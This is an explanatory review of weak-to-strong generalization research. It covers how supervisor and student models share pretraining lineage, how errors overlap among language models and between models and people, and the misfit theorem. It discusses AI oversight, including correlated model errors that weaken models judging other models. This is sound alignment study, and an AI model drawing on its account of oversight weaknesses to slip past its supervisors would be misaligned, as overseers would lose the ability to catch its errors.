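# Shared pretraining between weak supervisors and strong students in weak-to-strong generalization

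## How weak-to-strong experiments pair their models

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on labels produced by a less capable model and becomes more accurate than that model. AI safety researchers study it because they expect people to become the weaker supervisors, training and checking AI systems whose work they can no longer fully judge. An experiment on this situation needs a supervisor that is reliably worse than its student, and correct answers reliable enough to score both. A small language model can serve as an inexpensive supervisor on tasks where true answers exist.

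Weak-to-strong experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor. The small and large models usually come from one developer, who built them to the same design and trained them on the same text. An AI system learns from human writing, but it is not a larger version of its human supervisor. If related models represent tasks similarly and fail on the same examples, some of the measured gain or shortfall may come from their shared design and training text.

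### The three-model procedure

The standard procedure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. It starts from pretrained models, which have learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus and have had no further training. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions and replaced each model's text-producing final layer with one that has two outputs. The procedure then has three steps.

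1. They fine-tune a small model on the true labels of one half of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor. They run it on the other half and keep its predictions, in the form of probabilities, as weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. This is the strong student, and its fine-tuning includes no true labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

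All three get a score on held-out questions with true answers. The summary statistic is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 65% of test questions, the ceiling on 85% and the student on 77%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 65% and have a PGR of 0. PGR is noisier when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the gap is only two points, a one-point change in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

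On the language tasks, students built from GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst on reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred. PGR there was usually around 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2.

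Burns and colleagues also tried to make the student copy less. Their confidence loss adds a second term to the training objective:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that depart from a target. The student's prediction is $f(x)$, the weak label is $f_w(x)$, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction hardened to 0 or 1 at a threshold $t$, which is adjusted so that half of each batch falls on each side. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student predicts 0.8, and the threshold is below 0.8. When $\alpha$ is 0.75, the effective target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student's prediction further from the weak label. With the smallest supervisor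 and the largest student, this loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

Much of the later theory concerns a model's representation of an input, the internal vector of numbers it computes before producing an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier (here logistic regression) fitted to those vectors while the model stays frozen, so its accuracy indicates how directly the answer can be read from the representation. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels before fitting a probe with true labels, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the true answer easier to read from the representation, which suggests that these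 labels help the student use something it had already learned in pretraining.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make that dependence explicit in a simplified mathematical model. Earlier results had shown that learning from a random start fails in this model. They prove that the student can beat its supervisor when pretraining places it close enough to a good solution, and that its improvement then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. Because the student's success depends so heavily on pretraining, what the two models' pretraining had in common deserves more attention than the footnote it got.

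### What the models share

Burns and colleagues explain in a footnote to their introduction that their models have the same general architecture and pretraining dataset as GPT-4, and that the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not among them. The models span seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is therefore a small model from the same family as GPT-4, with roughly GPT-2's ability.

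Later papers often shorten "GPT-2-level" to "GPT-2". Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write that the two models were GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4's pretraining dataset was much larger. The smallest models in the series drew on the same dataset as GPT-4, though they may well have processed less text. The paper's theorem, which ties the student's gain to its misfit with the weak labels, does not depend on this error. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) repeats the description and cites the original GPT-2 paper. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) both use "GPT-2-level".

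The headline language results come from one series of models. Having the original GPT-2 supervise GPT-4 would be a different test, because those models come from two generations, were trained on different data, and split text into tokens differently. *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) lists a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and about 100,000 for GPT-4. Readers who confuse the two tests will think the effect has already been shown to hold between models from different series.

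The code that OpenAI released alongside the paper may have added to the confusion, because it includes the actual GPT-2. It is a re-implementation for public models, with settings that differ somewhat from the paper's. It lists four sizes of GPT-2, followed by three sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family. The script trains each model on labels from that model and every earlier one in the list, so a full run includes both pairs within one family and pairs with a GPT-2 supervisor and a Qwen student.

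"Same family" is itself a bundle of things. Pretraining lineage has at least six parts:

- the corpus, or the text itself;
- the data order, in which training passes through that text;
- the architecture, or the design of the network;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the network processes;
- the initial weights, the random numbers from which training starts;
- the training recipe, such as the optimizer and learning rate.

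Two models of different sizes cannot start from identical weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes, but they can share everything else. *Pythia* (2023), an open research suite, comes close to this by using a consistent architecture and training models of every size on the same data in the same order. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends the suite with ten random seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. It keeps the corpus, code and hyperparameters fixed, so researchers can vary the seed alone.

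Open-weight replications vary in how much of the original setup they preserve. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published one on the same 22 language datasets and a few others. It used models from different families, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. The team does not discuss this change in pairing. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for a difference.

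Even this pair is not wholly unrelated, because both tokenizers appear to build on OpenAI's. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Qwen's developers started with GPT-4's vocabulary and added Chinese and other words until it had about 152,000 entries. Qwen1.5 presumably has the same tokenizer, because it came between Qwen and Qwen2, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an identical one with a single vocabulary for all model sizes. Meta took 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tokenizer library and added 28,000 for other languages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The two models therefore probably split most English sentences in much the same places. Neither developer has published its corpus, so outsiders cannot tell how many web pages appear in both.

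| Part of lineage | GPT-4 series (Burns and colleagues) | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B (EleutherAI) | Two sizes of *Pythia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Same dataset | Separate; overlap unknown | Same |
| Data order | Undisclosed | Different | Same |
| Architecture | Same general design | Both Transformers; details differ | Same design |
| Tokenizer | Undisclosed | Different, with a largely common base | Same |
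| Initial weights | Different | Different | Different |
| Training recipe | Undisclosed | Different | Largely the same |

Models from a single developer can also be only loosely related. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base. Both are Qwen models, but they are generations apart, and only the supervisor had chat training. They chose this pair because the performance gap was large, the supervisor was better than chance, and training runs were fast.

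### Two opposite predictions

Burns and colleagues named two ways their setup differs from humans supervising superhuman systems. The first is imitation saliency. A future model that has learned from human text will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, including their mistakes, whereas pretraining had not explicitly taught their strong models to imitate small ones. Copying may therefore be less of a problem in the experiment than it will be later. The second is pretraining leakage. The pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the tasks, which could make the knowledge artificially easy to elicit. To avoid this, they ran a separate image-recognition test in which AlexNet supervised DINO models. They also cautioned more generally that weak models may make different kinds of errors from humans. They did not list shared lineage as a difference or treat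 it as a separate variable, though it is relevant to both imitation and the kinds of errors, and its effect could go in either direction.

Shared pretraining could lower the gain, because shared features may make the supervisor's errors easy to copy. Fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including the wrong ones. If the small model gets a question wrong because it relies on a shallow cue, and the large model represents that cue in a similar form, the large model needs only a small adjustment to reproduce the mistake. A supervisor with an unrelated representation might make errors that the student can barely fit, and those errors would behave more like random noise, which tends to average out. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two equally able students, the one that better imitates the weak labels will generalize worse, and their tests with constructed errors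 are consistent with this.

Shared pretraining could also raise the gain, because shared features may help the student infer the task from the weak labels. Charikar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well because it picked up the essence of the task from its supervisor's labels. That should be easier when the correct labels follow distinctions the student already represents.

Wen and colleagues used autonomous AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude to search for better ways to train a strong student on weak labels. One of the agents' methods, overlap density, gives this some indirect support. It scores each training example partly by how well the student's own frozen representation predicts the weak label, and keeps the best-scoring half. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on a chat preference dataset, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. But the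 score also uses the supervisor's uncertainty and the density of nearby examples, and the selection may work mainly by discarding wrong labels. The experiment also did not compare related and unrelated supervisors.

The earlier worked example, applied to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, shows how each effect would change the results. The supervisor gets 350 questions wrong. If the student repeats 200 of those errors and adds 30 of its own, it gets 230 wrong, for an accuracy of 77% and a PGR of 0.6. If shared pretraining makes the supervisor's errors easier to copy, the student repeats more of them. With 260 repeated errors and the same 30 new ones, accuracy falls to 71% and PGR to 0.3. If shared pretraining makes the labels clearer to the student, it could make fewer errors of both kinds. With 160 repeated errors and 10 new ones, accuracy is 83% and PGR is 0.9.

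Overall agreement between student and supervisor does not distinguish the two cases. In the original example it is 82%, made up of 620 shared right answers and 200 shared wrong ones, and an increase in either would raise it. Burns and colleagues separated these two kinds of agreement on the language tasks. Their plainly fine-tuned students repeated some of the supervisor's errors, but larger students repeated fewer than smaller ones did. This is some evidence against the copying worry, at least when the student is much larger than the supervisor. But every supervisor in the comparison came from the student's own series, so we can't tell whether an equally accurate supervisor from another series would have passed on more errors or fewer.

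## How much errors overlap between related models, unrelated models and people

Whether a supervisor from another model series would pass on fewer errors depends partly on how many errors it shares with the student before weak-to-strong training. Researchers have measured this overlap for hundreds of language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests, but much less often between models and people. A raw count of shared mistakes is a poor measure of this overlap, because two models that fail often will sometimes make the same mistakes by chance.

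### Correcting for chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced a measure called error consistency in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It starts from the observed overlap, $c_{\text{obs}}$, which is the fraction of questions on which both parties are right or both are wrong. It then subtracts the overlap that two independent test-takers with the same accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$, would produce, and divides by the largest value that difference could take:

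$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Two models that each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly make 200 errors each. If those errors were independent, the models would both be wrong on 40 questions and both right on 640, so their expected overlap is (40 + 640) / 1,000 = 0.68. If they instead share 100 errors, at least one model is wrong on 300 questions and both are right on the other 700, so their observed overlap is (100 + 700) / 1,000 = 0.80. Error consistency is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It would be 1 if the models erred on the same 200 questions and −0.25 if they shared no errors.

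Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a replacement called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form, but both terms change:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

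$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ the answer options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The observed term is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. In the expected term, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models put on the correct option, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong options.

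CAPA therefore distinguishes between different wrong answers. Suppose the 1,000 questions have four options each and both models are always fully confident. CAPA is 0.28 if they pick the same wrong option on 50 of their 100 shared errors, and 0.42 if they do so on all 100. Using probabilities also avoids exaggerating small differences between models. If one model splits two options 49 to 51 and another splits them 51 to 49, they give opposite answers even though their probabilities hardly differ.

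A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so CAPA and error consistency give the same value for fully confident models. The language tasks of Burns and colleagues are yes-or-no questions, so overlap there depends only on whether supervisor and student fail on the same questions. Many of the measurements below instead compare which wrong answers two models choose when both fail.

Both formulas also assume that every question is equally hard. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the other 500 right. Each still scores 80% overall. Even if their errors on the hard half are completely independent, they will share 80 errors instead of the 40 expected if all questions were equally hard, and error consistency will be 0.25. A positive score can therefore come from differences in question difficulty rather than from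 anything the models have in common.

### Same company, different company

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if models chose at random among the wrong options. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, and the average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

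In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, making 1,800 combinations. The researchers scored 450 of these by hand and calculated how far each model's scores differed from theirs. For models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that comes from the method, since an unusual human score shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

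Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the effects of company, architecture and accuracy. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by 7.6. On HELM, where many developers do not disclose their architectures, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 points. In the résumé test, sharing a company raised the correlation by 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero.

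Models' accuracy also mattered, and on HELM it mattered much more than whether they came from the same company. The HELM coefficients imply that two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on errors about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face data, the difference is about 5 points. The two leaderboards list different kinds of model, which may explain the contrast. Hugging Face lists many models that outsiders fine-tuned from a developer's base model, so two entries with the same architecture may also have started from the same trained weights. HELM mostly lists separate releases from larger companies.

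In the full regression on the Hugging Face data, agreement fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size between two models. A weak supervisor and its student differ in size by design, so their errors probably overlap somewhat less than those of two sibling models of equal size.

Company names are also an unreliable guide to whether models share an origin. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and Llama 3.1 70B text model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, as expected given that the vision model builds on the text model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. If an experimenter used one of these two models as the supervisor and the other as the student, the pair would count as mixed-family by company name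 despite this overlap in errors.

Models in some families make similar errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. All 666 pairs of models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would have by choosing at random. When Bradley grouped the models by how closely their errors matched, Anthropic's models formed one cluster and Meta's Llama models largely formed another. Bradley also found that the most extreme agreement came mostly from flawed questions. At least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer on seven questions, and six of those had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option.

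Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as accuracy rose. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its band. They counted only pairs from different developers, so that models trained on the output of another model from the same developer could not drive the result. The pattern appeared on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and also held within individual subject categories.

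Goel and colleagues' search for a cause was preliminary. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They also looked at Mamba, an alternative to the usual Transformer architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' errors differ. The trend worries them partly because, in their own weak-to-strong runs, students gained more from supervisors whose errors differed from the students' own.

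### Newer measurements across providers

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison of model families. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can simply look up. Each model answered each question about 350 times. For each model and question, they averaged the error over these answers, in powers of ten, and then correlated the averages between models. Pairs from the same family correlated at 0.833 and pairs from different families at 0.825, a difference well within the noise.

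A few questions with very large or very small answers inflate both figures. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several ways of limiting these questions' influence, and the average over all pairs fell to between 0.64 and 0.67. They also checked the answer key and flagged 29 questions as suspect. Removing these reduced the models' typical shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key are not the main cause of that error, unlike in Bradley's near-unanimous cases.

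Pairs from the same generation of one family scored slightly higher, at 0.871 against 0.824 for the rest. These pairs, such as the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, are the closest match to the series that Burns and colleagues used. The list of models appears to contain only about six such pairs, all from Qwen, so the estimate is weak. But if belonging to one series made a very large difference to errors, it should still have been visible.

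Averaging over hundreds of answers also hides some of the independence between models. Single answers from two different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model, so asking a second model adds more information than asking the first one again.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures overlap on a task closer to reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Language models judged which of two replies was better. On RewardBench, a standard test of this kind, the errors of leading commercial models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42. The average was 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so sharing a provider made no visible difference.

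The leading models and a set of weaker open-weight models shared fewer errors with each other than models within either group did. This overlap can be measured as an effective number of votes, which is the number of fully independent judges that would provide the same information. Six leading models were worth 1.88 votes on RewardBench, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the same addition raised it from 1.96 to 3.11. Because a weak-to-strong experiment pairs a weak model with a strong one, its two models may share fewer errors than the figures for leading models suggest. But the open-weight judges differed from the leading models in both origin and ability, so either could explain the gain.

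*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on three sets of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The panel was worth about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Under the standard formula, $N$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $r$ are worth $N / (1 + (N-1)r)$ independent votes, so a value of 2.2 for nine judges corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, close to the RewardBench figure.

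Part of this overlap could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and counted only agreement beyond what those estimates predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average pair still scored about 0.14. The correction doesn't account for difficulty, so some of the remaining overlap may come from questions that nearly every model fails.

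Tieman and Markou compared pairs of models by how similar their free-form writing was, rather than by provider. They measured similarity with a compression program, which needs less space to store two texts together when the texts follow similar patterns. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar scored 0.086. Pairs of models therefore vary quite a lot in how independent they are, and their ordinary output may help to identify the more independent pairs.

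In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports a smaller, exploratory check on GPT and Claude models. The two smaller of the three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than the models' general preferences among the options would produce.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest error correlation between models from major providers, but its measure exaggerates the correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events that had already been decided, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error is therefore negative or zero when the event happened and positive or zero when it did not. If half the events happened, and two forecasters who knew nothing each stated 50%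 plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would correlate at about 0.86, so little can be inferred from the 0.77 about what the three models have in common.

Overlap may also be lower on open-ended work. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), four models translated passages from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. Among 150 passages where at least one model made a major error, 132 had a major error from only one model, and none had one from all four. This result is also biased, but in the opposite direction, toward too little overlap. The study judged only translations that strayed far from the reference versions, which left 322 of the 600 translations of those passages unjudged, and some of these may contain the same errors. Still, a translation can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models are less likely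 to make exactly the same mistake.

### How far a mixed-family pair is from an independent one

Four of these comparisons include figures for both related and unrelated models. For Kim and colleagues, the table shows the agreement their regression predicts for two models of average accuracy.

| Comparison | Measure | Related | Unrelated | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 54% (same company and architecture) | 40% | 13% |
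| Kim and colleagues, HELM, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 62% (same company) | 60% | 33% |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, 15 models | Correlation of average errors | 0.833 (same family) | 0.825 | 0 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, RewardBench | Correlation of judging errors | 0.40 (all Gemini) | 0.42 | 0 |

On HELM, choosing the second model from a different company removes only about 7% of the agreement above chance. On the Hugging Face data, changing both company and architecture removes about a third. In the other two comparisons, changing family or provider makes no measurable difference. The overlap in a mixed-family pair is therefore much closer to that of a same-family pair than to that of an independent pair. Switching families in an experiment reduces overlap only modestly, so overlap may still matter even if the student's gain barely changes.

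These figures describe released models answering test questions. A weak supervisor is first fine-tuned on true labels for a single task, which changes which questions it gets wrong. It is also much smaller than its student, and both the size coefficient and the mixed panel of judges suggest that the size gap lowers the overlap. Overlap in a weak-to-strong experiment could therefore be well below the level in the table. The small effect of family is more transferable, because it appears in tests as different as exam questions, numerical estimates and preference judgements.

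Several factors could explain why errors also overlap between models from different companies. Developers train on much of the same public web data, use similar architectures, and tune their models towards similar ideas of a good answer. Some also train on the output of other companies' models. Correlations between the errors of finished models cannot separate the effects of these factors from one another or from the effect of question difficulty.

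### Do people make the same mistakes?

When humans supervise AI systems, what matters is how much a person's errors overlap with a model's. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied error consistency to image recognition and found that classifiers with different architectures made very similar mistakes, while the overlap between classifiers and people was barely above chance. If the same held for language, any experiment with two models would greatly overstate how often a human supervisor and an AI system err on the same tasks.

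There are two reasons to doubt that it carries over. First, as Goel and colleagues note, a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. Second, an image classifier learns from pictures with short labels, whereas a language model learns from what people have written, including their misconceptions. A person and a model can pick up the same false belief from the same articles, so human text may itself be a shared origin. A human supervisor and an AI system would then be related somewhat as two models from different companies are.

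Exam data provide some support for this. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option questions, each of which had been answered by at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. The larger models were towards the top of that range.

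This result is not directly comparable with the 60% agreement between models on HELM, although both tests use four-option questions. Liu and colleagues compared each model with the most popular mistake among many students, and an individual student often makes a different one. One of their Qwen models chose the students' first, second and third most common mistakes 54%, 31% and 15% of the time. If 30%, 20% and 15% of students chose those three wrong options, as in an example from Liu and colleagues, the model would match a randomly chosen mistaken student only about 38% of the time. That is above chance but well below 60%, though the comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions.

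Liu and colleagues also correlated the probability a model gave each wrong answer with the share of students who chose it. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 when the model chose a letter, and under 0.2 when it scored the full text of each answer. Both analyses consider only the wrong answers, so they don't measure whether models and students fail on the same questions, which is the only kind of error overlap possible in a yes-or-no task.

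Two newer studies compare how people and models reason, with somewhat different results. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models short everyday problems with a word missing. Changing a single word could make a problem easier or harder for both, even when the problem still seemed to require the same understanding of the situation. The models were also very similar to one another in which problems they got right and wrong. The researchers considered whether some participants had secretly used a chatbot, which would create false similarity between people and models. This is less likely because they had verified the participants through a recruitment service and collected the answers before recent AI agents appeared.

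*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted incorrect solutions by the kind of mistake behind them. Models and people had similar error profiles, but task order affected people more strongly and more consistently than it affected models. People can carry over a habit from the previous problem, get tired or lose track, and a model trained on human writing would not necessarily have the same lapses at the same moments. Similar profiles also do not imply shared errors, since two test-takers can make the same kinds of mistake in the same proportions on different questions.

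Spiro makes the strongest claim for inheritance, concluding that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Spiro compared the average bias of the models' forecasts with that of forecasts by users of Metaculus, a prediction website, across five topics. For questions decided before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.87. But that correlation is based on only five points and depends heavily on one of them, technology, where both groups overestimated by 25 percentage points on a sample of 16 questions. Without technology, the correlation in Spiro's published figures falls to about 0.55 across the other four topics. For questions decided after the release, the correlation between the two groups' biases was −0.28.

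Spiro also contrasts the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of human forecasters, but that range comes from other people's earlier research, probably on different questions and with different measures. The same 568 questions came with the website users' combined forecast, so Spiro could have correlated the errors in that forecast with each model's errors, but did not report doing so. Such a correlation would have needed a correction for the shared outcome.

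Even when people and models really do make similar errors, shared text may not be the cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 of their models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. They note that people's judgements of magnitude are biased towards the middle in much the same way. Any person or model with little information should do this regardless of shared text, because moving an uncertain estimate towards a typical value reduces the average error. A person and a model may also both get an obscure fact wrong just because neither has come across it.

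On balance, the evidence suggests that people and models share more errors than chance would predict, but fewer than two models share with each other. The exam data and the weaker order effects both fit this. The size of the gap is uncertain because studies have rarely given people and models the same yes-or-no questions and corrected for chance and difficulty in the same way. If this ordering is right, using a supervisor model from another company makes an experiment only slightly more like one with a human supervisor.

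A model trained on human text can learn to predict human mistakes that it doesn't make itself, which no measure of error overlap captures. For example, a capable student may answer a question about a popular myth correctly, yet predict with confidence that most people would get it wrong. If the student learns to imitate its supervisor's errors, a problem Burns and colleagues raised, a human supervisor could share fewer errors with it at the start than a small model does and still pass on more in training.

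## The misfit theorem and what shared representations do to it

A student trained on flawed labels usually disagrees with some of them. The best-known theory of weak-to-strong generalization links the student's improvement to the size of this disagreement, called the misfit. Charikar and colleagues proved the link for a simplified kind of student. Their proof shows that the student drops the supervisor's errors that it cannot express and keeps the rest, so shared pretraining matters if it affects which errors the student can express.

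### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns tasks with numerical answers, such as scoring an essay. For an input $x$, let $y(x)$ be the true answer, $g(x)$ the supervisor's label and $s(x)$ the student's answer after training. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference over all inputs, $\|a-b\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[(a(x)-b(x))^2]$. The theorem then reads:

$$\|s-y\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-y\|^2 - \|s-g\|^2$$

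The student's squared error is at most the supervisor's squared error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.3, the student's is at most 0.7.

The result depends on four assumptions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The set $V$ of functions the student can learn is convex, so the average of any two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. A frozen representation with a trainable linear output layer meets this condition.
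- The true answer $y$ lies in $V$, a condition known as realizability.
- Training finds the function in $V$ that is closest to the supervisor over all inputs, not just over a sample.

There is no assumption about the supervisor, whose labels can be any function of the input.

The proof treats training as a projection. By the last assumption, $s$ is the point of $V$ nearest to $g$. Both $s$ and $y$ lie in $V$, and $V$ is convex, so every point on the line between them is in $V$ too. Moving a small fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ towards $y$ therefore cannot bring the student closer to $g$:

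$$\|g-s-t(y-s)\|^2 \ge \|g-s\|^2$$

Expanding the left side, cancelling $\|g-s\|^2$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\langle g-s,\, y-s\rangle \le 0$, where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the average of $a(x)b(x)$. Geometrically, the angle at $s$ between the direction of the supervisor and the direction of the truth is at least 90 degrees. Expanding the supervisor's error around $s$ then gives

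$$\|g-y\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-y\|^2 - 2\langle g-s,\, y-s\rangle \;\ge\; \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-y\|^2$$

which rearranges to the theorem. It is Pythagoras' theorem for a triangle whose angle may be wider than a right angle. If the student's output layer can use any weights at all, $V$ is a full linear space and the student can also move directly away from $y$. The angle is then exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit.

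A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions. If the student's best available function has error $\varepsilon$ and training uses $n$ weak labels, the bound loosens by terms proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. Both terms shrink slowly, and halving the second takes 16 times as many labels.

### How closely gain tracked misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic tasks, each a random linear function of the output of a random five-layer network. They trained a two-layer network for the weak representation and an eight-layer network for the strong one, both on the same ten pretraining tasks. They then froze both representations and ran the weak-to-strong procedure on 100 new tasks. In another version, they made both representations by adding random noise to the weights of the five-layer network, with noise five times as large for the weak model.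 The gain almost equaled the misfit in both versions, even though the weak and strong models had a common origin.

Misfit matched the gain less closely on real data. For three molecular datasets, the student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. The supervisors were two-layer versions given the same pretraining for only two epochs. In the published averages, the gain fell short of the misfit for all eight supervisors on all three datasets, though Charikar and colleagues conclude that misfit accurately characterizes the gain. On Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the shortfall was 0.04 to 0.17, with student errors between 1.07 and 1.24. On ESOL, a dataset on solubility in water, the shortfall was 1.1 to 3.4. For four of the ESOL supervisors, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error.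 Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms from the second theorem are not negligible there.

Misfit was more useful for ranking students. Charikar and colleagues suggest training one student per supervisor and keeping the student with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. This method picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL but not on the third dataset, FreeSolv.

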